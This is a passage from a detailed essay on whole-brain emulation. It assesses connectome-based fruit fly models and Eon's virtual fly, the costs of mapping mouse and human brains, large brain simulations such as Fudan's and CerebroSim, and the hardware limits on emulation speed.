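The model gave a similar result for touch. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Only the first group activated that neuron in the model, although one might expect both to from the wiring diagram. Recordings from live flies showed the same result. The second group probably failed to activate the neuron because it also excites other neurons that inhibit it. This is good evidence that simulating a connectome can reveal more than inspecting the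 wiring diagram.

As with the worm, some of the model's failures come from what a wiring diagram leaves out. The model missed the role of a neuron called Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides. It also handles inhibition badly, because inhibiting a neuron that is already silent has no effect.

### What the reported accuracy measures

Shiu and colleagues report that 91 per cent of the 164 predictions they could test agreed with experiments. Most of the predictions are about whether something happens, such as whether a neuron responds to water or whether silencing it makes a fly less likely to feed. None are about how a fly moves about or about exact firing rates, which the researchers think the model is unlikely to get right.

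A single experiment supplied 106 of the 164. The team activated 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause movement, and ten of them did. Four of the other 95 also caused movement, so the model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. This is probably the source of Eon's claim that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy", in a text reprinted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*.

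But only 14 of the 106 types moved the proboscis, so always predicting no movement would have been right 87 per cent of the time. The model found ten of the 14 with only one false alarm, which is more informative than its accuracy across all 106. On the other 58 predictions, its accuracy was 84 per cent. These results are impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but they cover only two of the fly's many behaviours, both of them reflex-like.

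### Eon's virtual fly

Eon is a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering. Its video shows a virtual fly following taste cues towards banana slices, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, then walking on and eating. Futurism reported that Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". He added that it was not a reinforcement learning policy, which would be a program trained by trial and error to act like a fly.

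A few days later, Eon Systems explained its method in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had combined Shiu's brain model with NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual body with 87 joints that moves under simulated physics. When the body touches sugar or dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, the program reads the activity of a few output neurons, and the body moves for 15 milliseconds before the cycle repeats.

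| In the video | What the connectome model computed | What came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food | Activity of a few neurons linked to turning and forward speed | How strongly they affect the body, which the team set by hand, and leg movements from a controller trained to imitate real flies |
| Grooming | Activity of neurons that trigger antennal grooming | The grooming movements |
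| Eating | Activity of MN9 | The body's response to it |
| Seeing | Almost nothing that affected behaviour | A separate model of the fly's visual system |

The brain model therefore influenced when the fly turned, groomed or ate, while other software computed how to move its legs. The brain model could not have produced the steps because FlyWire's map stops at the neck, and a fly's walking rhythm comes from its nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. Researchers reported in spring 2026 that three neurons there can generate the rhythm, according to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies*. Eon used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from a fly's brain.

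Eon acknowledges most of this. It describes the visual activity as somewhat "decorative" and admits that learning, hunger and other internal states are largely missing. It also says the work does not prove that wiring alone is enough to recover everything a fly does, which is a much weaker position than the claim in its announcement.

### The dispute over the upload

Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* compares Eon's fly to a puppet. A body with balance and walking already built in can turn even a badly timed signal into a convincing step. The virtual world was also so simple that the fly may have had only one sensible action at each moment. The glowing neurons in the video could easily mislead viewers, because they belonged to the separate vision model, not the one that steered the fly.

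Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*) that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. *The digital sphinx* describes an example from Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington. The group connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body, and the fly walked once they had used reinforcement learning to train a second network to translate the worm's neural activity into leg movements.

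The sphinx shows that realistic walking is poor evidence for a realistic brain. How much this counts against Eon depends on how the company connected its brain model to the body. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, but Eon says it set the links between brain and body by hand and used controllers trained by imitation. If Eon is right, no trained link could have made up for a meaningless brain model, and the decisions to turn or groom may really have depended on the fly's wiring, though the walking would still have come from the controllers.

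Reviewers at the journal eLife agreed with the sphinx paper's warning but pointed out that the experiment itself lacked controls, such as a randomly connected network in place of the worm's. One reviewer added that worms also move rhythmically, so their wiring might supply something useful for walking.

Eon could test its claim in a similar way, by shuffling the connections in the embodied model and seeing whether the fly still finds the banana. Shiu's 2024 paper includes this test for MN9, but Eon's account of the virtual fly doesn't. Carboncopies also proposes looking inside the model, for instance to see whether it has the internal compass that tracks a living fly's direction.

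Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the virtual fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and that he would prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Either term fits the evidence better than "upload". Eon's fly could have only those memories preserved in the wiring of the animal whose brain FlyWire mapped, and nobody has tested for them.

### Other fly models up to late 2026

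Eon was also not the first to use the whole fly connectome to move a virtual body. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, presents flyGNN, an artificial neural network with the same connections as FlyWire's map. It can make a simulated fly start walking, go straight and turn. flyGNN passes messages between artificial units and does not simulate spiking neurons, so Wissner-Gross's claim to be first depends on what counts as an emulation.

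Newer maps include the nerve cord. One, published in *Nature* in June 2026, covers a female fly's brain and nerve cord together. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*, it contains clusters of neurons linked to behaviours such as walking, feeding and grooming. A model built on such a map could in principle generate its own steps, which would remove one of the main objections to Eon's fly.

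A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord has about 166,700 neurons, and hobbyists soon put versions of it into video games. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes a version that uses the same kind of simple neuron as Shiu's model and compresses the wiring to about 23 megabytes. These projects show how easy it is to copy a connectome once someone has made it. They are weak evidence of progress towards emulation, because the game supplies the body and nobody has compared the results with a real fly.

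### Do these models count as emulations?

Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum for an emulation has five requirements.

| Requirement | Shiu's model (2024) | Eon's virtual fly (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the neurons | 91.5 per cent of FlyWire's final count | About 140,000 neurons by Eon's account, which would meet it |
| An accurate connectome at the level of synapses | Largely met, without electrical synapses | The same |
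| A diversity of cell types | Barely met: neurons differ only in being excitatory or inhibitory | The same, apart from 64 cell types in the separate vision model |
| At least "point neurons", which have a voltage but no shape | Met | Met |
| Time steps short enough for spikes | Met | Met in the brain, though it exchanges signals with the body only every 15 milliseconds |

Shiu's model meets the first requirement at the main report's threshold of 90 per cent, but the web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at 95 per cent. The third requirement is the most doubtful for both models, because a simple division into excitatory and inhibitory neurons is the most basic form of diversity on Zanichelli and colleagues' scale. Both models are therefore borderline candidates for emulation, and flyGNN is the weaker one because it lacks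 spiking neurons.

The minimum, as the web edition summarises it, doesn't require plasticity or chemical signals outside the synapses. Shiu is one of the report's five authors and owns shares in Eon, as the report declares. His co-author Schons sets a stricter standard in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, arguing that a viable emulation must also include plasticity, some non-neuronal cells and systems such as hormones. He says that no existing model has everything on his list. Shiu's model has no plasticity, so running it 1,000 times faster than a living fly would make it respond to sugar 1,000 times sooner but wouldn't enable it to learn where the sugar was.

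### When a fly emulation might come, and what it would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues think neuroscientists are now collecting enough data to emulate brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of fruit flies and young zebrafish. Schons writes that the first such emulations could arrive "within years". That timing is plausible for a model that meets the minimum, since Shiu's model is already close, but much less certain for one that learns as a fly does.

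Mapping is no longer the main expense. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 a neuron, a new map of a fly's brain would cost about $14 million. Measuring how the neurons behave in a living fly, and building and testing the model, would cost extra.

Testing a fly emulation will be difficult even with enough money. As of 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The closest attempts covered about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain, usually too slowly to detect individual spikes. Researchers could therefore build a fly emulation before they have the whole-brain recordings needed to test it.

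## Scanning a mouse brain and then a human one

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fruit fly, and a human has about 86 billion. Nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse brain. By late 2025, according to Schons, the largest piece of rodent brain that anyone had imaged in enough detail to map its wiring was about one cubic millimetre, or about a five-hundredth of a mouse's brain. Cost estimates for mapping the whole brain range from about $100 million to more than $20 billion, depending mostly on how much manual work is assumed.

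### From a dead brain to a wiring diagram

Every method that can show all the synapses destroys the brain. The steps are much the same as for the fly. Technicians preserve the brain's structure with chemicals, slice the brain and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. The slices can be only tens of nanometres thick, because the finest nerve fibres are no wider than that. Software then traces the neurons, and people proofread the result for places where the software has split one neuron in two or merged two into one.

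In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated what it would take to scan a mouse brain. Schons summarises the estimate in his essay for Asimov Press. Twenty electron microscopes would run day and night for about five years and produce 500 petabytes of images, at a cost of $200–300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. Proofreading accounts for at least 95 per cent of the total cost. Balwit gives about the same share for the fruit fly in *Barcoding Brains*.

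Computing used to be a serious obstacle too. In 2022, processing a mouse brain scan on 1,000 graphics chips would have taken 226 years. Schons says better software and chips have since cut this to one or two years.

Proofreading takes so long because errors build up along the length of a neuron. If the software makes a mistake in a fraction e of slices, and a neuron passes through n slices, then

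expected errors = e × n

chance of no errors = (1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose the software tracing a neuron's branch has a 0.001 per cent chance of error at each slice, and each slice is 30 nanometres thick. A one-millimetre branch passes through about 33,000 slices, so it has a 72 per cent chance of being traced without error. Over one centimetre, the software makes 3.3 errors on average, and the chance of none is under 4 per cent. Correcting a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, but a complex mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. The Wellcome report allowed about 100,000 person-years of labour, or roughly three hours for the average mouse neuron.

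### How the estimate fell to $100 million

Schons now thinks a project could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He credits expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and an AI tracing tool called PATHFINDER. His figure matches an earlier projection by E11 Bio, the non-profit developing the barcodes, so the two estimates may not be independent.

In expansion microscopy, researchers soak the tissue in a substance much like the absorbent gel in nappies, whose negatively charged chains repel one another and make the tissue swell. A light microscope can't separate points closer than about 250 nanometres. In tissue swollen to 20 times its original width, this corresponds to 12.5 nanometres in the original tissue, which is fine enough to follow nerve fibres. Light microscopes are usually much cheaper than electron microscopes, which cost a million dollars or more and need rooms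 free of vibration.

Expansion microscopy works on small samples but is still slow. Researchers using one version, LICONN, imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours on a standard microscope. At that rate, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, compared with 100 years for one of Wellcome's electron microscopes. To save time, expansion microscopy would need much faster microscopes or many cheap ones.

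E11 Bio's barcodes are meant to make proofreading unnecessary. Engineered viruses carry genes for about 20 protein tags into the brain of a living animal, and each neuron produces a random subset of the tags. After the animal dies, researchers wash the expanded tissue with glowing antibodies that stick to the tags, so every part of a neuron shows the same combination. If two fragments have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron, even if the software failed to trace the fibre between them.

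Twenty tags, each present or absent, allow about a million combinations, and Balwit puts the number available at more than 100,000. Neither number is enough to give each of 70 million neurons its own barcode, but software only has to choose between fragments that could plausibly join. If all the combinations were equally common, two random neurons would share a barcode less than once in 100,000 times. E11 Bio (2024) presented early results from a study with several academic laboratories and promised a trial version for others to use. Balwit writes that nobody yet knows how much labour the barcodes will save.

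PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025, offers the largest saving anyone has quantified. Schons calculates that it lets proofreaders check 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, 84 times the rate in the Wellcome report. Dividing Wellcome's $7–21 billion by 84 gives $83–250 million. Imaging would add $200–300 million, for a total of about $280–550 million, so PATHFINDER alone doesn't bring the cost down to $100 million. Nobody has tried it on a whole mammalian brain, where neurons run much further than in a small sample and give the software more chances to make mistakes.

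A first mouse brain would also cost more than later ones. Schons's own budget has $150–250 million of initial spending and then $30–90 million for each brain. If F is the initial spending and M the cost of each brain, a project that maps n brains pays an average of

F / n + M

With middle values of $200 million for the fixed cost and $60 million for each brain, mapping one mouse brain costs $260 million, and the average falls to $100 million only when five are mapped. The $100 million figure is therefore better understood as the average cost per mouse in a programme that maps several.

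### Progress in 2026 and the missing recordings

The US National Institutes of Health began a more cautious programme in 2023. It aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. A thirtieth would be about 17 times the largest sample so far, a cubic millimetre on which the MICrONS project spent about $100 million, including the cost of recording its neurons.

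The Decoder's *startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March 2026 that Eon Systems planned to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years. Schons's optimistic schedule allows five years for the wiring diagram alone. Eon could still run a model of that size by 2028 if it guessed most of the connections from statistics, but the model would not reproduce any particular mouse's brain. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle that builds mouse brain models, wrote that scientists had modelled only certain regions of the mouse brain. The model it gave as an example has 230,000 neurons, about 0.3 per cent of the total.

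A complete map would not show how each neuron behaves. Researchers have recorded only 1 to 2 per cent of a mouse's neurons at once, and Schons thinks that recording all of them is decades away. He suggests training an AI to predict activity from structure, much as speech recognition software learns to turn sound into text. A 2021 study of the mouse cortex partly supports this approach, because the size of a synapse predicted its strength.

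Under Schons's proposal, researchers would record two cubic millimetres of each mouse's brain for about ten hours and then map the same tissue. One cubic millimetre would come from the same region in every mouse, so that researchers could compare individuals, and the other from a different place each time. Each mouse would supply 20 "cubic-millimetre-hours" of data. Schons doesn't know whether a working prototype would need 100, 1,000 or 10,000 cubic-millimetre-hours, or 5, 50 or 500 mice. At his estimate of $0.5–5 million per cubic millimetre, 50 mice would cost $50–500 million and 500 would cost up to $5 billion. He calls the idea speculative and says it might fail entirely. If it does, even a perfect wiring diagram of a mouse brain could leave modellers where those working on the worm have been since 1986.

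### The cost of a human scan

The simplest way to estimate a human scan is to scale up by volume. A human brain occupies about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, 2,400 times as much as a mouse's 500. If a microscope images r cubic millimetres a year, a brain of volume V takes

V / r microscope-years

Wellcome's 20 electron microscopes would image 500 cubic millimetres in five years, so each would image 5 cubic millimetres a year (r = 5). At that rate, a human brain would take 240,000 microscope-years, and finishing in five years would require 48,000 microscopes.

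| Assumption | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopes at Wellcome's rate | 100 microscope-years | 240,000 microscope-years |
| Expansion microscopy at LICONN's speed | 370 microscope-years | 890,000 microscope-years |
| The same, with microscopes 56 times as fast | 7 microscope-years | 16,000 microscope-years |
| Imaging at Wellcome's cost | $200–300 million | $480–720 billion |
| Proofreading at Wellcome's cost | $7–21 billion | $17–50 trillion |
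| Proofreading 84 times as fast | $83–250 million | $200–600 billion |
| Whole map at Schons's cost for each extra brain | $30–90 million | $72–216 billion |

Microscopes 56 times as fast as LICONN's already exist. They light up a whole plane of tissue at once, but their images are too coarse for tracing nerve fibres. The estimate of 16,000 microscope-years assumes that someone will combine their speed with LICONN's detail. All the human figures also assume that costs rise in proportion to volume. Mass production would probably make the equipment cheaper, but the longer neurons in a human brain would make proofreading harder.

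Estimating by neuron count instead of volume gives somewhat lower costs. At the $100 a neuron that Zanichelli and colleagues give for recent zebrafish maps, a human map would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons's estimate of $30–90 million per mouse works out at 43 cents to $1.29 a neuron, or $37–110 billion for a human. This is about half the estimate by volume, because neurons are more thinly spread in a human brain. At 10 cents a neuron, a human map would cost $8.6 billion, which Schons compares with past scientific megaprojects such as the James Webb Space Telescope. No one has mapped any brain for even $10 a neuron, so reaching 10 cents depends on prices continuing to fall.

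The images would fill about a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes. Schons reckons that even after compression they would take up a small percentage of the world's digital storage. A human brain swollen to 24 times its original width would fill 18 cubic metres and weigh about 19 tonnes, so technicians would have to cut it up and process it in pieces. Barcodes may not help, since using them would require sending engineered viruses throughout a living person's brain before the scan.

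Most of the saving so far has come from AI that does the proofreaders' work. Better AI therefore makes emulation cheaper, but it also makes some other kind of human-level AI more likely to arrive first. Faster thinking would speed up only part of the job. With enough computers, a very fast AI might trace every neuron in a human brain in an afternoon, but the gel would still take hours to set and swell, and the microscopes would still have to scan every piece.

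### What happens if a scan misses something

Suppose a team scans a person's brain with electron microscopes, which can't tell one receptor from another, and learns ten years later that an accurate emulation depends on the mixture of two receptors at each synapse. The team can't go back and measure the mixture, because the slices no longer preserve it. If the brain had been a mouse's, the team could scan another mouse and still learn how mouse brains work in general, but the information missing from a person's scan might include what made that person's memories different from anyone else's.

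Expansion microscopy reduces this danger because researchers can label some proteins with antibodies, wash the antibodies out and then label others. But the preparation rinses away fats and sodium ions and leaves mainly proteins, so labelling more proteins would not recover the fats if they turned out to matter. Each extra round also takes time. If one round shows five proteins and an emulation needs fifty, the microscopes must scan the whole brain ten times, and the total rises from 16,000 microscope-years to 160,000. Nobody knows how many proteins are necessary. Schons treats 500 as a reasonable upper bound.

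Experiments on mice could reveal many of these mistakes in advance. A team could teach a mouse to find its way through a maze, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation knew the route. This would be a much better test of whether the scan had captured the mouse's memories than watching a virtual mouse walk. Even if the test succeeded, the same labels might not be enough for a human brain, and no other animal could provide a proper test of some abilities, such as language.

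### Digital twins fitted to recordings

Some researchers avoid the destructive scan by modelling recordings of living brains. They often call the result a "digital twin", although Shiu has also used the term for Eon's fly, which does contain a wiring diagram. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, describes a twin of the part of a mouse's brain that processes vision. It is an AI model that a team from Stanford and elsewhere trained on large datasets from mouse brains, and it predicts how neurons respond to images.

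In November 2026, Stanford announced a much larger project for humans. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to record roughly 100 people over five years, for a total of about 14,000 hours, or about 140 hours each, and use the recordings to train an AI model. Private donors are funding the project, but Stanford has not disclosed the amount. The Transmitter reports that questions remain about whether the project is feasible and scientifically useful.

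The volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, answer questions that test their memory, and describe what they experienced. One machine uses a strong magnetic field to measure blood oxygen, which shows where the brain is active to within about a millimetre. Another measures the brain's own magnetic fields, which change within milliseconds. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes that a model made to match both kinds of recording and people's behaviour will reveal brain activity in finer detail than either machine can measure. The institute hopes the result will rival recordings from inside the skull.

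This is possible for some patterns of activity, since two blurred views together contain more information than one. But a cubic millimetre of brain contains tens of thousands of neurons, and neither machine can resolve individual neurons. As with the worm's neurons A and B, many different sets of connections would produce the same total. The team will test its model on recordings left out of training, but even accurate predictions would not show which set of connections is correct.

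A digital twin of this kind is a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary, so it could not recover a memory that never affected the recordings. It could still be useful in medicine, for example by predicting how a patient's brain would respond to a treatment.

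## The simulation of 86 billion neurons and the speed of an emulation

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai has simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain without a scan of every synapse. They estimated part of the wiring from MRI scans and filled in the rest at random. At its slowest, the model took about two minutes to simulate one second of brain activity.

### How the Fudan team built its model

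*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation based on scans of the paper's senior author, Jianfeng Feng. The team divided the scanned brain into 23,863 cubes, each three millimetres wide, and gave each cube neurons in proportion to its grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the cell bodies. An average cube of cortex, the brain's outer layer, held about 830,000 neurons. A second type of scan, which detects how water moves along nerve fibres, gave the rough odds that neurons in one cube connect to neurons in another. For connections within the cortex, the team used proportions from the visual cortex of cats. They set the connections between individual neurons, and the strengths of those connections, at random.

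The simulation used the same simple kind of neuron as Shiu's fly model and ran on 14,012 GPUs, graphics chips that do many calculations at once. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, 79 seconds at 15 times a second and 119 seconds at 30. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time therefore applies only to the highest of these firing rates. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons dates the work to 2024 and writes that it covered about five minutes of biological time. At the slowest speed, that would take about ten hours to compute.

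The reported total of 47.8 trillion synapses is 556 per neuron, which Schons considers five to ten times too few. The simulation may have had even fewer. Lu and colleagues gave most neurons in the cortex about 1,000 inputs and those in the cerebellum, which has 80 per cent of the neurons, about 100. These settings give about 24 trillion connections, half the reported total. Perhaps the total counts each connection twice, because each acts through two types of receptor.

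### What a match with a brain scan is worth

Lu and colleagues fitted a smaller version of the model, with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, to Feng's own brain scans, which measure blood oxygen. They then drew the settings for the full model from the fitted ones, and report that larger networks produced very similar signals. At rest, the average correlation between model and scan was 0.93, but they had fitted the model to those same signals. If a network with 0.2 per cent of the neurons can match the scan, the match is no evidence that the full model simulates the other 99.8 per cent correctly.

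In a harder test, Feng rated how pleasant he found a series of pictures. The team fitted the input to the model's main visual area and let the activity spread. The model's activity correlated with his real scans at 0.98 in the fitted area, but at an average of only 0.53 across the brain. Ratings predicted from the model's activity correlated with his actual ratings at 0.575 over 30 trials, so they accounted for about a third of the variation. The model had captured something about how activity spreads through his brain, but this is far from reproducing his thoughts.

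The Fudan model is not an emulation, because it lacks the accurate connectome that even Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum requires. Its synapses could not hold Feng's memories, since their strengths are random numbers that never change. The model also omits the signal delays that real nerve fibres impose. It does show that existing machines can store and update a network with as many neurons as a human brain.

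### Larger and faster simulations since

Feng, Lyu and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University reported in *CerebroSim* (September 2026) a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many synapses as Fudan's. It ran on 18,432 nodes (separate computers linked together) of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The model includes signal delays, but its wiring is also based on MRI and chance. Its synapses are fixed because the team thinks biologists don't yet know enough to set the rules of plasticity for a whole brain.

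A supercomputer can simulate far fewer neurons when each is modelled in more detail. Feng and colleagues describe a simulation of a mouse's cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with 9 million neurons modelled in much more biological detail. It used 145,728 nodes, or about 62 neurons per node. CerebroSim has about 4.7 million neurons per node, though its nodes are also more powerful.

The fastest simulations are of much smaller networks. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to speed up a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of brain surface. The model has about a billion synapses and 100,000 neurons, about a millionth of the number in a human brain. In 2014 it took several minutes to simulate one second of activity. By 2023 a cluster of 35 FPGAs, chips with reconfigurable circuits, ran it 20 times faster than real time.

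### Computing needs by level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 what a human emulation running in real time would require:

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | Simple neurons and their synapses | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Neurons divided into many parts, each with its own electrical state | 10,000 | 10²² |
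| Metabolism | About 100 chemicals in each part | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Proteins | About 1,000 proteins and other chemicals in each part | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Single molecules | The position and movement of 10²⁵ molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ |

The computing requirement is the number of parts to track, multiplied by the operations each part needs per step and the number of steps per second. For electrophysiology, 10¹⁵ parts × 1,000 operations × 10,000 steps gives 10²² operations per second. Tracking single molecules would take 10¹⁵ steps per second, which is one reason the last row is so far from feasible.

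The more realistic of two reference models in Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 report falls between the first two rows. In this model, each neuron has five parts, and synapses can weaken or strengthen briefly but cannot form lasting memories. The model needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 98 per cent of it for synapses. That is 140,000 times the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that Karnofsky assumed for one copy of a human-level AI. The hardware he thought could run 317 million AIs could run only about 2,300 of these emulations.

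### Why memory and links matter more than FLOP/s

A processor must fetch a synapse's current state from memory before it can use it in a calculation. The calculation is short, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Spikes add another delay because they often have to reach neurons stored on other chips. *Digital Twin Brain* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), another paper on the Fudan project, found that communication and memory access limited the simulation more than calculation did.

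We can see the difference by counting how many chips the 2025 model would need. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 67 trillion suitable operations a second, hold 80 gigabytes and read about three terabytes a second from its memory. Suppose a brain has 170 trillion synapses, each takes 16 bytes, and the program updates every one 10,000 times a second:

| Requirement | Amount needed | H100 chips |
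|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 209,000 |
| Storing the synapses | 2.7 million gigabytes | 34,000 |
| Reading the synapses from memory | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second | 9 million |

Reading from memory takes over 40 times as many chips as calculation. A better program can avoid most of this work. If a neuron fires about once a second, its synapses are idle in nearly all of the 10,000 steps, so the program can ignore a synapse until a spike arrives and then calculate how the synapse has changed since the last spike. This reduces both reading and calculation, but the machine still has to store all the synapses, so its size then depends mainly on memory capacity.

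Such a model uses little of a supercomputer's calculating power. CerebroSim sustained 24.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, only about 1 per cent of the theoretical peak of its nodes. The average message between processors was 357 bytes, but the network works efficiently only with messages of several thousand bytes, so Feng and colleagues grouped messages going the same way. In a smaller test, they also cut memory use by 78 per cent by not storing synapses. The program generates the synapses from random numbers, so it can produce the same ones again whenever a neuron fires. A real person's synapses would have to be stored, because they formed over a lifetime and can't be regenerated this way.

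### Time steps and the speed limit

Simulators usually advance in small steps. At each step the program updates every neuron, sends out the spikes and moves on. Senk and colleagues give 0.1 milliseconds, or 100 microseconds, as the longest usual step for the cortex model. At a speed factor of N, the computer has to finish each step in

t = 100 / N microseconds

Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so it covers 30,000 / N metres in one step.

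| Speed factor | Time for each step | Distance light travels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 30 km |
| 5 | 20 microseconds | 6 km |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | 300 m |
| 1,000 | 0.1 microseconds | 30 m |
| 10,000 | 0.01 microseconds | 3 m |

At 10,000 times real time, the speed Bostrom imagined, a 2 GHz processor completes 20 clock cycles per step. In that time, a signal could not cross a large room, let alone a hall of thousands of chips.

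Existing equipment reaches its limit at much lower speeds. One message between neighbouring LineShine nodes takes 1.07 microseconds, longer than a whole simulation step would last at 100 times real time. Senk and colleagues describe a GPU program that launches four calculations in each step. Each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds, so the program can't exceed about 10 times real time, however small the network.

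### What the first emulations might cost

One rough estimate from 2026 is that the first human emulations would run at most about five times faster than a brain and cost about $40,000 an hour. It is based on the five-part neurons of the 2025 report, with lasting plasticity added. Plasticity increases the memory needed for each synapse, but lower numerical precision and removing some of the weakest synapses reduce the total to about 2 million gigabytes. This requires roughly 20,000 H100s, at $2 an hour each. Depending on how many synapses are removed, the number of chips could range from 10,000 to 40,000.

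The number of chips limits how fast the emulation can run. Each chip would hold 4.3 million neurons, and updating a neuron takes about 345 operations, so each chip must do about 1.5 billion operations per step. At 130 trillion operations a second (the H100's rate at lower precision), that takes 11 microseconds. Running five times faster than a brain leaves nine microseconds of each step for spikes and messages. At ten times faster, each step would last only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the calculation alone.

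An owner with more money could run the emulation faster. Ten times as many chips would cut the calculation to 1.1 microseconds. If messages added only one microsecond, the emulation could run nearly 50 times faster than a brain, at $400,000 an hour. One microsecond is optimistic, because messages in a machine this large would pass through several links, but the limit of five still depends partly on money. Beyond about 100 times real time, extra chips don't help unless the links between them also get faster.

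The owner has to rent all 20,000 chips just to store the brain, so running it at five times human speed costs little more than running it at normal speed. In Hanson's economy, by contrast, memory is a small part of the cost of a fast emulation, and the price rises in proportion to speed. At five times human speed, the cost of an hour of thought falls from $40,000 to $8,000, but a skilled worker who costs $200 an hour would still be 40 times cheaper. If the world had 100 million such chips and used them for nothing else, it could run only 5,000 emulations at once.

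### How the limit might rise

Longer time steps would give the computer more time for each update. Lu and colleagues updated neurons as rarely as once a millisecond, which allows ten times as long. Compared with much finer steps, this changed the neurons' voltages by about 5 per cent over one second, and the errors tended to grow over longer periods. They considered this acceptable for matching scans taken every 0.8 seconds. It is unknown whether a person's character would survive years of such errors, though it might if the errors were no larger than the brain's own noise.

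A spike takes time to travel along a nerve fibre, which also gives the computer more time to deliver it. In CerebroSim the average delay is 76 steps, though the shortest is one, and the program sends many spikes early while it continues calculating. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to cross a brain, an emulation running 10,000 times faster has one microsecond to deliver it, enough for light to travel 300 metres. The speed of light therefore doesn't rule out Bostrom's example, provided the chips holding closely connected neurons are close together.

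Special hardware can avoid steps. BrainScaleS, developed at Heidelberg, gives each neuron its own analogue circuit, whose voltage changes continuously like a cell's but 10,000 times faster. It comes close to the purpose-built circuitry that Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind, and it is the best evidence that such speeds are physically possible for brain-like networks. So far only a reduced version of the one-square-millimetre model fits on it, and a human brain would require roughly a million times as much hardware. BrainScaleS uses about 12 billionths of a joule each time a spike crosses a synapse, so 100 trillion synapses that each carry one spike a second would need 1.2 megawatts in real time. At 10,000 times real time they would need 12 gigawatts, the output of about a dozen large nuclear reactors. Senk and colleagues put the energy used by a real synapse 100,000 to a million times lower,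 so there is room to improve on BrainScaleS's efficiency.

Among digital machines, they consider 100 times real time plausible for the small cortex model on FPGAs and other dedicated hardware, if manufacturers build that hardware with finer circuitry. They think even 10 times real time would be hard to reach on ordinary processors and GPUs without much better algorithms. They also warn that learning, which a useful emulation would need, increases the computation any model needs, and that researchers still can't study learning in larger networks.

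Compression is the most uncertain option. Epoch AI's comparison of AI with human workers used 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a human brain, 14,000 times less than the 2025 model, which suggests that much of the biological detail may be unnecessary for thinking. Developers could train a simpler network to imitate the emulation and run that instead. The network could probably learn how a person answers a question from a few seconds of behaviour, but learning how that person's beliefs change over years might require running the slow emulation for years. The network would also be a simulation rather than an emulation, so developers could no longer trust it on the grounds that it works as the brain does.

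### Emulation as an example of a fast mind

Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that early emulations would probably run close to real time. An emulation running at five times human speed would take about 11 months to write the doctoral thesis that Bostrom's faster emulation writes in an afternoon. It would still be useful, because it could work without tiring and its owner could copy it, but people could follow what it was doing and respond.

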